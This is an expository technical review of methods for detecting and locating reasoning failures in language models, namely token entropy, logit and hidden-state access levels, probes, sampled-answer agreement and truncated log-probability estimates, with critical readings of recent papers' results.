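# Diagnosing reasoning failures in language models: output probabilities, the logit lens and hidden-state probes

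## What can be observed while a model reasons

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Given a mathematics or logic problem, current models usually write out intermediate work before the answer. A *trace* is everything the model generates in one attempt, including the answer. Some traces end in a wrong answer, and researchers who diagnose these failures want to detect the error, locate it and explain it, preferably before anyone relies on the result.

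Someone diagnosing a reasoning failure can examine the model's output and its internals. The output consists of the text and, where the provider returns them, the probabilities the model assigned to the words it might have written. The internals are the long lists of numbers that the network computes to produce each word. Two common tools for reading them are the *logit lens*, which converts intermediate numbers into word predictions, and the *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a label such as "this answer will be wrong". Both need access that users of commercial models seldom have, so it matters how much they add to what can be learned from the output.

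### One prediction from start to finish

A tokeniser first cuts a prompt such as "Calculate: 347+231 = " into *tokens*, entries in a fixed vocabulary. The prompt's format comes from *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025), which follows additions through the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with open weights (anyone can download and inspect its parameters). The sum comes from *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), by Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues. Models differ in how they cut up numbers. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues point out that "347" is one token in Llama 3 8B. The answer, "578", is also one token in that model, but Google's Gemma 2 9B works digit by digit and needs three predictions to produce it.

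The model then swaps each token for a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through its layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions; a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector they received. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as

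$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has made its addition. The vector at one layer and one position is a *hidden state*. Since layers add rather than overwrite, each hidden state equals the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers contributed.

The model computes the next token from the hidden state at the last position, here the space after the equals sign. By the late layers, this state holds much of the sum. Baeumel and colleagues found largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. In one demonstration, they recorded the activity of the units group while the model processed 261+512 (773) and inserted it while the model processed 347+231. The answer changed from 578 to 573, with only the last digit affected. Swaps of this kind worked this cleanly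 in about half of the additions they tried on Llama 3 8B, so the separation is real but imperfect.

After the last layer the model normalises the final hidden state, which fixes its length, and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix* $W$. This matrix has one row per vocabulary token, so the product has one score per token. These scores are the *logits*. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) puts the whole ending in one line:

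$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_L)), \qquad \mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that "578" has a logit of 10, "568" has 7, "588" has 6, and every other token is too low to matter. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, "578". Random sampling from these probabilities picks "588" about one time in sixty, so it can produce a wrong answer even when the model assigns the right one a high probability.

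The chosen token joins the input, and the computation runs again. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a closed loop, in which the internal state yields a token and the token shapes the next internal state. An early mistake therefore stays in the input of every later prediction. The loop can repeat many times. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller of the two open-weight models averages more than 20,000 reasoning tokens per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition.

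### What each level of access leaves out

An observer may see only the text, the text with the *top-k log probabilities* (the logarithms of the k highest next-token probabilities), the full logits, or the hidden states. The sizes below are for gpt-oss-120b.

| Level | What the observer has for each token | Missing compared with the row below |
|---|---|---|
| Text | One token out of 201,088 | The alternatives and all probabilities |
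| Top-k log probabilities | k values, often 20 | The rest of the vocabulary |
| Full logits | 201,088 scores | Every layer before the last; the length of the final vector |
| Hidden states | 36 layers × 2,880 numbers = 103,680 | |

A model's full logits contain almost the same information as its last hidden state, but they don't include the hidden states of the earlier layers, of which gpt-oss-120b has 35. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) proved that logits have only as many independent dimensions as the hidden state that produced them, because they are that state multiplied by a fixed matrix. For gpt-oss-120b, this means the 201,088 scores have at most 2,880 degrees of freedom. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) shows that someone who knows the weights of the output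 layer can recover the normalised final hidden state from a complete set of log probabilities. Normalisation removes the vector's length, apart from a trace left by a small stabilising constant. Log probabilities also lose any constant shared by all the logits, so logits of 15, 12 and 11 give the same probabilities as 10, 7 and 6.

Truncating the distribution to the top k tokens loses much more information. The observer can still subtract the listed total from one to find how much probability lies outside the list, but can't tell which tokens hold it. Chen and colleagues log the top 50 and rescale them to sum to one, so even the missing total can't be recovered. In principle, users can sometimes rebuild the full distribution. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) do this through interfaces that let users raise the logits of chosen tokens. For a 100,000-token vocabulary with five log probabilities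 per call, they estimate 25,000 calls per prediction, or about 800 after a costly preparatory stage. This makes the method impractical for monitoring a 20,000-token trace.

The last step turns probabilities into text and keeps only the chosen token, so a "578" written with probability 0.94 looks the same as one written with probability 0.40.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured these losses in *What do your logits know?*, using models that accept images. They showed a model a scene, asked whether a certain object was in it, and required a one-word answer. They then trained probes to recover the object's colour from each level. With eight colours, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.12. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the best hidden state gave 0.85, the two logits for "yes" and "no" gave 0.14, and a fixed set of a few dozen logits gave 0.84. When the researchers imitated a commercial interface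 by using only the 20 highest values for each query, accuracy never rose above 0.48. Nearly all the colour information therefore reached the logits, but much of it was lost when only the top 20 were visible. These results concern the contents of a picture, and signs that a chain of reasoning has failed may not survive in the same proportions.

Hidden states are determined by the weights and the text so far, so anyone who has both can compute them. In this strict sense, hidden states contain no facts about the problem that the text lacks, and keeping only the text loses no information. The hidden states also retain the information in the text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different inputs almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token, and reports no collisions in billions of tests on six models.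 Hidden states are still useful because the model has already processed the text, so a simple classifier may be able to extract information from them that it could not extract from the raw text.

Authors use the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box for these levels in incompatible ways. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) class text and logits as black-box, activations as grey-box, and only a graph of the computation as white-box. Fedzechkina and colleagues call output logits grey-box and all internals white-box. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) also classes returned probabilities as grey-box. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) use grey-box for both log probabilities and limited access to activations, and reserve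 white-box for full access, including fine-tuning. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses grey-box for the logs, prompts and tool records of a company that deploys someone else's model, rather than for probabilities. A claim that grey-box methods beat black-box ones is therefore nearly meaningless unless one knows which definition of grey-box it uses.

From here on, *black-box* refers to text and, where available, top-k log probabilities, and *white-box* refers to hidden states or other internals. Full logits fall between the two and are always named explicitly.

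### What counts as a failure

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) defines reasoning failures as responses that diverge significantly from expected logical coherence, contextual relevance or factual correctness. This definition is suitable for a catalogue, but an experiment needs a label that researchers can check, and there are three candidates.

The easiest failure to check is a wrong final answer, meaning anything other than 578. Another is a wrong step, such as writing "4+3=8" for the tens when adding column by column. The model then ends at 588 unless a later line corrects the 8 to a 7, in which case the trace contains a wrong step but a right answer. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the category "hollow convergence" for correct answers that rest on faulty reasoning. A wrong answer can also come from a trace whose only faulty step is the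 first. A detector that does well at finding wrong answers may do badly at finding wrong steps, and vice versa.

The third candidate is the step after which the model can no longer reach a correct answer. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, measure this with *rollouts*. They cut a trace after a given step, let the model continue from there several times, and record the share of continuations that reach the right answer. A trace counts as lost at the first step where this share is 0.1 or lower and stays that low for every later step. With 16 rollouts per step, the most they used, this allows at most one success. Checking the later steps prevents a step from being marked as lost only because its rollouts happened to fail.

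The rule sorts wrong traces into three kinds. In some, a correct answer was out of reach before the model wrote anything. In others, it was reachable until one step put it out of reach; the paper's example is a sign error in an otherwise sound approach. In the rest, it stayed reachable throughout, and another attempt might well have succeeded. "Unreachable" is relative to a particular model and threshold, so the written work may still be logically fixable, perhaps by a stronger model.

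*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar idea using a judge model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks. The judge marks a segment invalid if it introduces an error that prevents the correct final answer. This avoids sampling many continuations, but the judge assesses the text, while rollouts test what the model does next. The two methods can pick different steps in long traces that revise earlier work, as Subhnil and colleagues note about checkers that judge each step by itself.

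### Predicting, locating and explaining

*Predicting* a failure means saying that the trace with 588 is probably wrong. *Locating* it means pointing to the tens column, and *explaining* it means identifying what in the model's computation produced an 8 there. Success at one does not imply success at the others. Subhnil and colleagues therefore score prediction and location separately, and Zhao and colleagues object that probes can detect an internal state correlated with an error without showing why the computation went wrong.

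Explaining a failure also requires different evidence from predicting one. A probe that recovers a fact from a hidden state shows that the fact is available, but not that the model uses it, as Fedzechkina and colleagues stress. In their digit swap, Baeumel and colleagues tested use more directly by changing the model's internals and observing that the answer changed. Most of the evidence on reasoning failures concerns prediction, which is easier to test because it needs only a score for each trace and a label for whether the trace failed.

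### AUROC and entropy

The usual measure of prediction is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. Suppose a detector gives two wrong traces suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct traces scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a correct trace, the wrong trace has the higher score in all but one, where 0.4 is compared with 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means a perfect ordering.

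AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change it. It also ignores how rare failures are, which can make a detector look much more useful than it is. On a set of Boolean logic problems, the classifier built by Zhao and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.76, well above every other method they tested, but only 0.2% of the steps were wrong. A threshold that catches 95% of the wrong steps would also flag 79% of the correct ones. In a thousand steps, that is about two real errors and nearly 790 false alarms.

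The simplest detector that uses token probabilities is their *entropy*, which measures how widely a distribution spreads:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

For the probabilities 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 from the addition example, $H$ is about 0.27. If each of the three answers had probability 1/3, $H$ would be $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. The maximum for a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens is about 12.2.

Entropy depends on the probabilities, not on which tokens they belong to. If the model instead gave 0.936 to 588 and 0.017 to 578, $H$ would still be 0.27. A *stable-but-wrong failure* is a wrong answer with no sign of uncertainty in the token probabilities, and no entropy threshold can distinguish it from a confident correct answer.

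## Predicting wrong answers from next-token probabilities

Entropy describes a single prediction, but a trace contains hundreds or thousands of them, so a detector needs a rule for turning the whole sequence into one score. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed a rule that requires no training and works from a single attempt at the problem. It uses top-k log probabilities, so anyone with access to a commercial interface that returns them could apply it.

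### Computing the instability signal

The method is based on the idea that a model's predictions should become uncertain and change abruptly when its reasoning breaks down. At each step $t$, the method rescales the probabilities of the 50 most likely next tokens to sum to 1, which gives a distribution $\tilde p_t$ with entropy $H_t$. If the list held only three tokens, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18, dividing by their total of 0.90 would give 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

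The method then measures how far $\tilde p_t$ has moved from the previous step's distribution, using the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. This takes the average $M$ of the two distributions and measures how far each lies from it:

$$D_t = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p_t \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p_{t-1} \,\|\, M), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. A token that appears in only one of the two lists counts as probability zero in the other. $D_t$ ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), for distributions with no token in common.

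The instability at step $t$ is the sum of the two quantities, and the score for the trace is its highest value:

$$I_t = D_t + H_t, \qquad S = \max_t I_t.$$

Suppose three candidate tokens had probabilities (0.9, 0.1, 0) at the previous step and have (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) now. The entropy of the current distribution is about 1.03. The average of the two distributions is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The current distribution's divergence from that average is 0.092 and the previous one's is 0.157, so their mean, $D$, is about 0.12. Adding the entropy gives an $I$ of about 1.15. If no other step has a higher $I$, the trace's score is 1.15.

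### Results

Chen and colleagues tested six Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used GSM8K, whose test set has 1,319 grade-school word problems, and HotpotQA, with 7,405 questions that require combining facts from supplied passages. The AUROC columns show how well the score picks out wrong answers.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K AUROC, whole trace | GSM8K AUROC, first 50 tokens | HotpotQA AUROC, whole trace |
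|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.434 | 0.673 | 0.615 | 0.594 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.707 | 0.687 | 0.618 | 0.662 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.749 | 0.692 | 0.598 | 0.675 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.301 | 0.714 | 0.654 | 0.568 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.416 | 0.643 | 0.565 | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.500 | 0.644 | 0.581 | 0.654 |

Smaller runs on the first 300 GSM8K problems gave AUROCs of 0.657 to 0.741, so the results on these two datasets range from about 0.57 to 0.74. The paper's conclusion gives 0.78 as the top of the range, but the highest value in its tables is 0.741. AUROCs in this range are better than guessing but too low to decide which answers to trust.

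The paper gives confidence intervals only for the 1B Llama model on the 300 problems. Greedy decoding gave an AUROC of 0.657 (95% interval 0.553 to 0.756). Random sampling at a temperature of 0.7 gave 0.741 (0.636 to 0.834); higher temperatures make sampling more random. Both intervals exclude 0.5, but they overlap so much that the higher figure is poor evidence that the signal works better under sampling. For the full GSM8K runs, the usual large-sample formula gives a margin of about 0.03 either way.

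A longer trace has more chances to produce a high peak, so $S$ might just reflect length. To control for this, Chen and colleagues also took the peak over only the first 50 tokens. On the full GSM8K set, this lowered the AUROC by 0.06 to 0.09, and the early peak predicted wrong answers only weakly. On HotpotQA, the restriction made no difference for five of the six models. The HotpotQA prompt asked for a short, direct answer, so those results probably involve little written reasoning.

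The signal reversed on ReClor, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning. On 300 of its questions, the 1B Llama model had an AUROC of 0.054, meaning the few correct traces nearly always had higher peaks than the wrong ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to stable-but-wrong failures. But the model got just eight questions right (2.7%), while random guessing among the four options would score about 25%. Many of the 292 "failures" may have been marked wrong because of their format, since the scoring rule compared the first line of output with the reference answer. With eight successes and doubtful labels, the reversal is weak evidence about reasoning in either direction.

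### Whether the signal measures instability

Chen and colleagues tested the signal's components separately on the 300-problem Llama run. Peak entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.650, against 0.657 for the combined signal. Peak divergence alone had an AUROC of 0.511, which is close to guessing, although the signal's name implies that changes from one step to the next carry the information. In the first 50 tokens, the AUROCs were 0.648 for entropy, 0.418 for divergence and 0.664 for the combination. They report no interval for the difference between entropy and the combination, but 0.007 is tiny next to an interval 0.2 wide.

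Part of the reason is scale, since $D$ cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69, while entropy over 50 tokens can reach $\ln 50$, or 3.91. More importantly, $D$ is often near its maximum when nothing has gone wrong, because successive positions normally predict different tokens. A model that copies "347+231" may be almost certain of "+" at one step and almost certain of "231" at the next. These two distributions barely overlap, so $D$ is about 0.69 even though both predictions are confident and correct.

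Chen and colleagues' measurements fit this account. They compared the ten most probable tokens at the peak step with the ten at the step before. Of all the tokens on the two lists, 18% appeared on both in correct traces and 16% in wrong ones. Nearly every trace contains steps like these, so peak divergence is almost the same for all traces and cannot rank them. Adding it to entropy therefore barely changes the ranking that entropy gives alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that the saturation comes from keeping only the top 50 tokens. Truncation may contribute, but the step from "+" to "231" would have a divergence near $\ln 2$ even over the whole vocabulary.

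A shuffling test supports the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues put each trace's distributions in random order and recomputed the signal, so that $D$ compared steps that had not been adjacent. This should have removed most of the signal if sudden changes during the reasoning mattered much, but the AUROC fell only from 0.657 to 0.652.

They also prove an inequality that relates divergence to the hidden states $h_t$:

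$$D_t \ge \frac{\kappa^2\sigma^2}{8}\,\lVert h_t - h_{t-1}\rVert^2.$$

Here $\sigma$ describes how strongly changes in the hidden state affect the logits, and $\kappa$ how strongly changes in the logits affect the probabilities. The inequality guarantees some divergence when the internal change is large, but it does not show that a large divergence implies a large internal change, which a monitor would need. The guaranteed divergence is also tiny, because $\kappa$ cannot exceed one divided by the vocabulary size. With 100,000 tokens, $\kappa^2/8$ is at most about $10^{-11}$. Chen and colleagues offer the theorem as intuition and do not use it to set thresholds.

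On this evidence, $S$ is mostly the entropy of the most uncertain token in the trace, so "instability" is a misleading name for it. The score is still a usable predictor, and the paper also reports results on when the peak occurs.

### How the token cap affects the labels

Any AUROC depends on correct labels. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues stopped generation after 128 new tokens, and on GSM8K they took the last number in the output as the answer. Together, these choices can cause a sound solution to be marked wrong. If a model adds 347 and 231 column by column and generation stops right after "7+1=8", the recorded answer is 8 instead of 578.

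The 1B Llama model scored 0.123 on the first 300 GSM8K problems and 0.434 on the full set, which contains those 300. If both runs used the same settings, the model must have solved about 12% of the first 300 problems and 53% of the rest. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 0.430 on the 300 and 0.416 on the full set, so the first 300 problems are not unusually hard. The two Llama runs probably differed in how answers were generated or scored. The 128-token cap cannot explain the gap if both runs used it. All the confidence intervals, the comparison of entropy with divergence, and the shuffling test come from the 300-problem Llama run, whose accuracy is implausibly low.

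The full-set accuracies are also low compared with those in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), which gives GSM8K scores of 49.6% for the 0.5B model, 73.2% for 1.5B and 91.6% for 7B. Chen and colleagues recorded 30.1%, 41.6% and 50.0%. They used minimal prompts with no worked examples, which explains some of the shortfall. But the shortfall grows with model size, from about 20 points to 42, and stronger models should need less help from a prompt. Solutions cut off before the end would fit this pattern better. If the 7B model could have solved 91.6% of the problems given enough tokens, about five in six of its recorded failures were not reasoning failures. Chen and colleagues do not report how many solutions were cut off, which would help settle this.

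It is hard to say whether such errors would raise or lower the AUROC. Unfinished traces are long, so they have more chances of a high peak, and they count as wrong, which would make the signal look better than it is. But mislabelling sound reasoning as failed could hide a real relationship. Chen and colleagues argue that ranking measures are less sensitive than accuracy to the overall error rate. That is true when the questions are hard, but wrong labels can still distort these measures.

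### Using the shape of the whole trace

In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) used more of the trace than a single peak. They had five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, gave the reasoning models another 512 tokens if they had not finished, and discarded traces that still had no answer. They summarised each uncertainty measure with five numbers: its average in the early, middle and late parts of the trace, the slope of a straight line fitted to it, and how well that line fits. They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict from these numbers whether the answer was correct.

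On GSM8K, its AUROC ranged from 0.727 to 0.807. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.783, compared with 0.692 for Chen and colleagues' peak. Part of that gain may come from the longer token limit and the training rather than from the trace's shape. The best AUROC using only the first 300 tokens was 0.801.

Some of these features require information that a model's interface doesn't return. One uncertainty measure uses gradients with respect to all the model's parameters, and entropy requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary. The features that are harder to compute add little. Classifiers that used only entropy, or only $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen token, reached AUROCs of up to 0.78. Computing $p(1-p)$ along a trace requires only the log probability of each chosen token.

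Uncertainty generally fell more steeply during correct traces than during wrong ones. *ERR+* (2026) describes the same pattern in several large reasoning models on mathematics benchmarks, where average entropy drops and stays low in correct traces but remains high in wrong ones. The pattern is less reliable on other material. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, Grünefeld and colleagues' classifier scored 0.799 for Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.550 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.519 for Qwen2.5 0.5B.

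Individual entropy peaks are harder to interpret than the overall trend. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) examined Qwen3-8B's solutions to AIME problems, focusing on steps whose entropy was more than two standard deviations above their trace's average. Inspecting these steps was not enough to tell correct traces from wrong ones. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" sometimes appeared more often in correct traces, and wrong traces could be short.

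One of Grünefeld and colleagues' examples shows why the maximum uncertainty in a trace can reflect formatting rather than an error. Qwen 3 had to say how much more likely one result of rolling a die was than another. It correctly found probabilities of 50% and 25%, then read the question as asking for a ratio and answered 200% instead of 25%. When it settled on the ratio, its uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding 200 tokens. But the trace had many other peaks, and the largest came at its opening and at the "Final Answer" heading.

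### Stable-but-wrong failures

All these detectors rely on errors leaving some sign of uncertainty, so they miss stable-but-wrong failures, which leave none. A model that has learned a false rule, or that lacks a fact and substitutes a familiar one, can assign high probability to every token on the way to a wrong answer.

Chen and colleagues put a wrong trace in this category if its score is among the lowest fifth of the 300 traces. Because this cutoff is relative, the category can include at most 60 failures, however confident the model's errors are. Their breakdown shows that some wrong traces have scores in the lowest fifth, but it cannot show how common confident errors are in general.

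Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, used repeated sampling to give a stricter definition. They asked models short factual questions, took the greedy answer to each, and drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error *self-consistent* if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. They then tested detectors on equal numbers of self-consistent errors and errors that varied between samples.

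For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, token probability had an AUROC of 0.82 on the varying errors and 0.63 on the self-consistent ones. When the model was asked whether its answer was true, the probability it gave to "True" had AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.63. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures their spread, had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.46. Its drop follows almost from the definition, because the entropy is zero when every sample agrees, and no correct answer can have less. The drop for token probability is more informative because nothing in the definition guarantees it.

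Using a larger model may not reduce self-consistent errors, in which a model gives the same wrong answer across samples. Across nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, the number of these errors stayed level or rose slightly with size, while errors that varied between samples became much rarer. But different models seldom share self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Asking an unrelated model may therefore reveal a mistake that the first model would repeat if sampled again. The questions covered trivia and science rather than long derivations, so the rates may not carry over to mathematics.

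### What reasoning mode does to errors and confidence

Reasoning models are hard to compare with ordinary ones because they differ in training as well as in how much they write. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, September 2026) avoids this problem by using Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace from the same weights. The study covers the 8B and 32B versions in both modes, plus four other models, on 1,171 problems from five benchmarks. Each model answered each problem eight times.

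Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If $n$ answers are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular value $a$, the *collision index* is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Suppose five of eight attempts at 347+231 are wrong, with three giving 588, one giving 568 and one giving 573. Then $C$ is $(3\times2)/(5\times4)$, or 0.3. If all five give 588, $C$ is 1. Turning reasoning on raised the average $C$ in all ten comparisons (five benchmarks at two model sizes). On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the average rose from 0.379 to 0.509 for the 8B model. Nine of the comparisons could be restricted to problems on which both modes failed at least twice, and the average rose in all nine. Many of the individual intervals for the change include zero, so the evidence comes from the consistent direction of the change across comparisons.

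Reasoning still helped overall, reducing the share of problems with fewer than half the answers correct from 0.369 to 0.136 on average. But the models' remaining failures agreed with one another more.

Althoubi fitted a linear model that predicts correctness from six signals, including confidence in the final answer, measured as the log probability of the answer tokens. For Qwen3-8B, higher confidence raised predicted correctness with reasoning off (coefficient +0.129) but lowered it with reasoning on (−0.176). This is probably because the reasoning fixes the answer before the language model writes it out. If the reasoning ends with a sum of 588, the model will copy "588" with high probability whether or not the sum is right.

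The evidence for the sign change is weaker than the study's abstract suggests. For Qwen3-32B the coefficient was negative in both modes (−0.080 with reasoning off and −0.379 with it on), so its sign did not change. The coefficients have no confidence intervals, and with reasoning on, the 8B model had only 25 MATH-500 problems with two or more wrong answers. More importantly, each coefficient measures the effect of answer confidence with the other five signals, including agreement between samples, held fixed. Answer confidence can therefore have a negative coefficient and still be higher for correct answers when used alone. The result is a good reason to retest an answer-confidence threshold when switching modes, but it does not establish that confident answers from reasoning models are usually wrong.

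Trace length is a simpler predictor than these signals, and it works surprisingly well on MATH-500. Ranking answers by length alone, treating longer ones as more likely to be wrong, gave AUROCs between 0.838 and 0.929 across the eight model configurations, with similar results with and without reasoning. On multiple-choice benchmarks, the range was only 0.521 to 0.798. Length also explained the apparent value of counting words such as "maybe" and "wait". For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, the AUROC of that count fell from 0.807 to 0.474 once Althoubi removed the part that length could predict. Chen and colleagues compared their signal with other entropy statistics but not with length alone, so how much it adds to a token count is unknown.

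### Entropy over several sampled answers

*Entropy over sampled answers* is calculated from several completed answers, unlike token entropy, which is calculated from a single next-token distribution. It can be computed without log probabilities by asking the model the same question repeatedly, grouping identical answers and applying the entropy formula to each group's share of the total. If eight attempts give 578 six times, 588 once and 568 once, the shares are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and the entropy is about 0.74. If all eight answers agree, the entropy is zero.

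In Althoubi's tests, it was far more dependable than entropy at the answer tokens. Its AUROC averaged between 0.828 and 0.879 across the five benchmarks for every model, and never fell below 0.599 on any single benchmark. Answer-token entropy averaged between 0.453 and 0.621, and its AUROC for Olmo-3-Think-32B was 0.389 on MATH-500 but 0.803 on AIME.

Agreement seems to predict wrong answers slightly less well when reasoning is on, as one would expect if wrong answers then match each other more often. For Qwen3-8B, turning reasoning on lowered the AUROC of simple agreement from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500, and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four benchmarks together. The AUROC also fell in both comparisons for the 32B model, though the result varied between individual benchmarks.

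Multiple-choice tests impose a further limit, since a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one. If a model has accuracy $a$ and random choice would succeed with probability $c$, Althoubi estimates the share of questions it really knows as $K = (a-c)/(1-c)$. The highest possible AUROC is then

$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac12\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}.$$

Gemma 3 12B correctly answered 38.6% of the four-option questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 18% of them, and no signal from its output could exceed an AUROC of about 0.735. Against that limit, its agreement score of 0.605 is less poor than it looks beside results from open-ended mathematics.

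A confidence signal with a good AUROC also does not guarantee better answers. Althoubi used confidence signals to weight the votes of the eight samples in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. After correction for the number of tests, none beat a plain majority vote.

The main drawback of generating several answers is the number of tokens required. For the two Qwen3 models, one answer took 6,324 tokens on average with reasoning on and 1,405 with it off, so eight answers take about 50,600 and 11,200 tokens, respectively. Chen and colleagues' signal needs no extra tokens because it uses probabilities the model has already computed.

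Fewer samples may be enough if agreement among the sampled answers is combined with the model's stated confidence. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open-weight reasoning models on mathematics, science and the humanities. In mathematics, agreement alone had an AUROC of 0.706 with two samples, 0.761 with five and 0.794 with eight. Stated confidence from a single sample had an AUROC of 0.713. Averaging the two measures gave 0.842 with two samples, which was better than agreement among eight samples and took about a quarter of the compute to generate. Using eight samples raised the combined score only to 0.884.

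## What a full-vocabulary check can and cannot validate

Interfaces that return log probabilities usually return them for only the most likely tokens. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports a limit of 20 for OpenAI and DeepSeek, and Chen and colleagues logged 50. Any entropy computed from such a list is an estimate, and a pattern in it could come from the truncation rather than from the model. Researchers can test for this with a *full-logit control*, which means recomputing the signal from the whole vocabulary on a model whose weights they have and checking whether the result holds.

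### Entropy from an incomplete list

*AdaKP* (2026), which describes a way of choosing hints during reinforcement learning, relies on the entropy of the top 20 tokens and derives its exact error. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability missing from the list, $\hat H$ the entropy of the listed tokens after rescaling, and $H_{\text{tail}}$ the entropy of the unlisted tokens after the same treatment. The true entropy is then

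$$H = H_2(\varepsilon) + (1-\varepsilon)\hat H + \varepsilon H_{\text{tail}}, \qquad H_2(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\ln\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon).$$

The first term is the uncertainty about whether the next token is on the list. Rescaling keeps only $\hat H$. The table applies the formula to three invented predictions, assuming an interface that lists three tokens.

| Prediction | Listed probabilities | Unlisted probability | Entropy, rescaled list | Entropy, one extra token | True entropy |
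|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, shared by 2 tokens | 0.94 | 1.17 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, shared by 1,000 tokens | 0.94 | 1.17 | 1.86 |
| C | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | none | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

Rescaling gives A and B the same entropy and C a higher one, although C is the least uncertain of the three. A detector's AUROC depends only on ranking, so a reversal like this does more harm than a uniform underestimate.

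Instead of rescaling, *Certain but not Probable?* and *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025) both assign all the missing probability to a single additional token, as in the "one extra token" column. This keeps the first two terms of the formula and drops only the last, so the estimate never exceeds the true entropy. C now correctly ranks last, but A and B are still tied because the list doesn't show how many tokens share the missing 0.1. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* found the gap negligible with 5 or 10 listed tokens, but it used GPT-4o to transcribe text from images, a task that probably leaves fewer plausible next tokens than a proof does.

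Rescaling a true top-k list can underestimate entropy but never overestimate it. For any number $j$, the $j$ most likely tokens hold at least as large a share after rescaling as before, so entropy can only fall or stay the same. According to *AdaKP*, rescaling can also overestimate entropy, for instance when the listed tokens are about equally likely and one high-probability token is missing, but a true top-k list would include that token.

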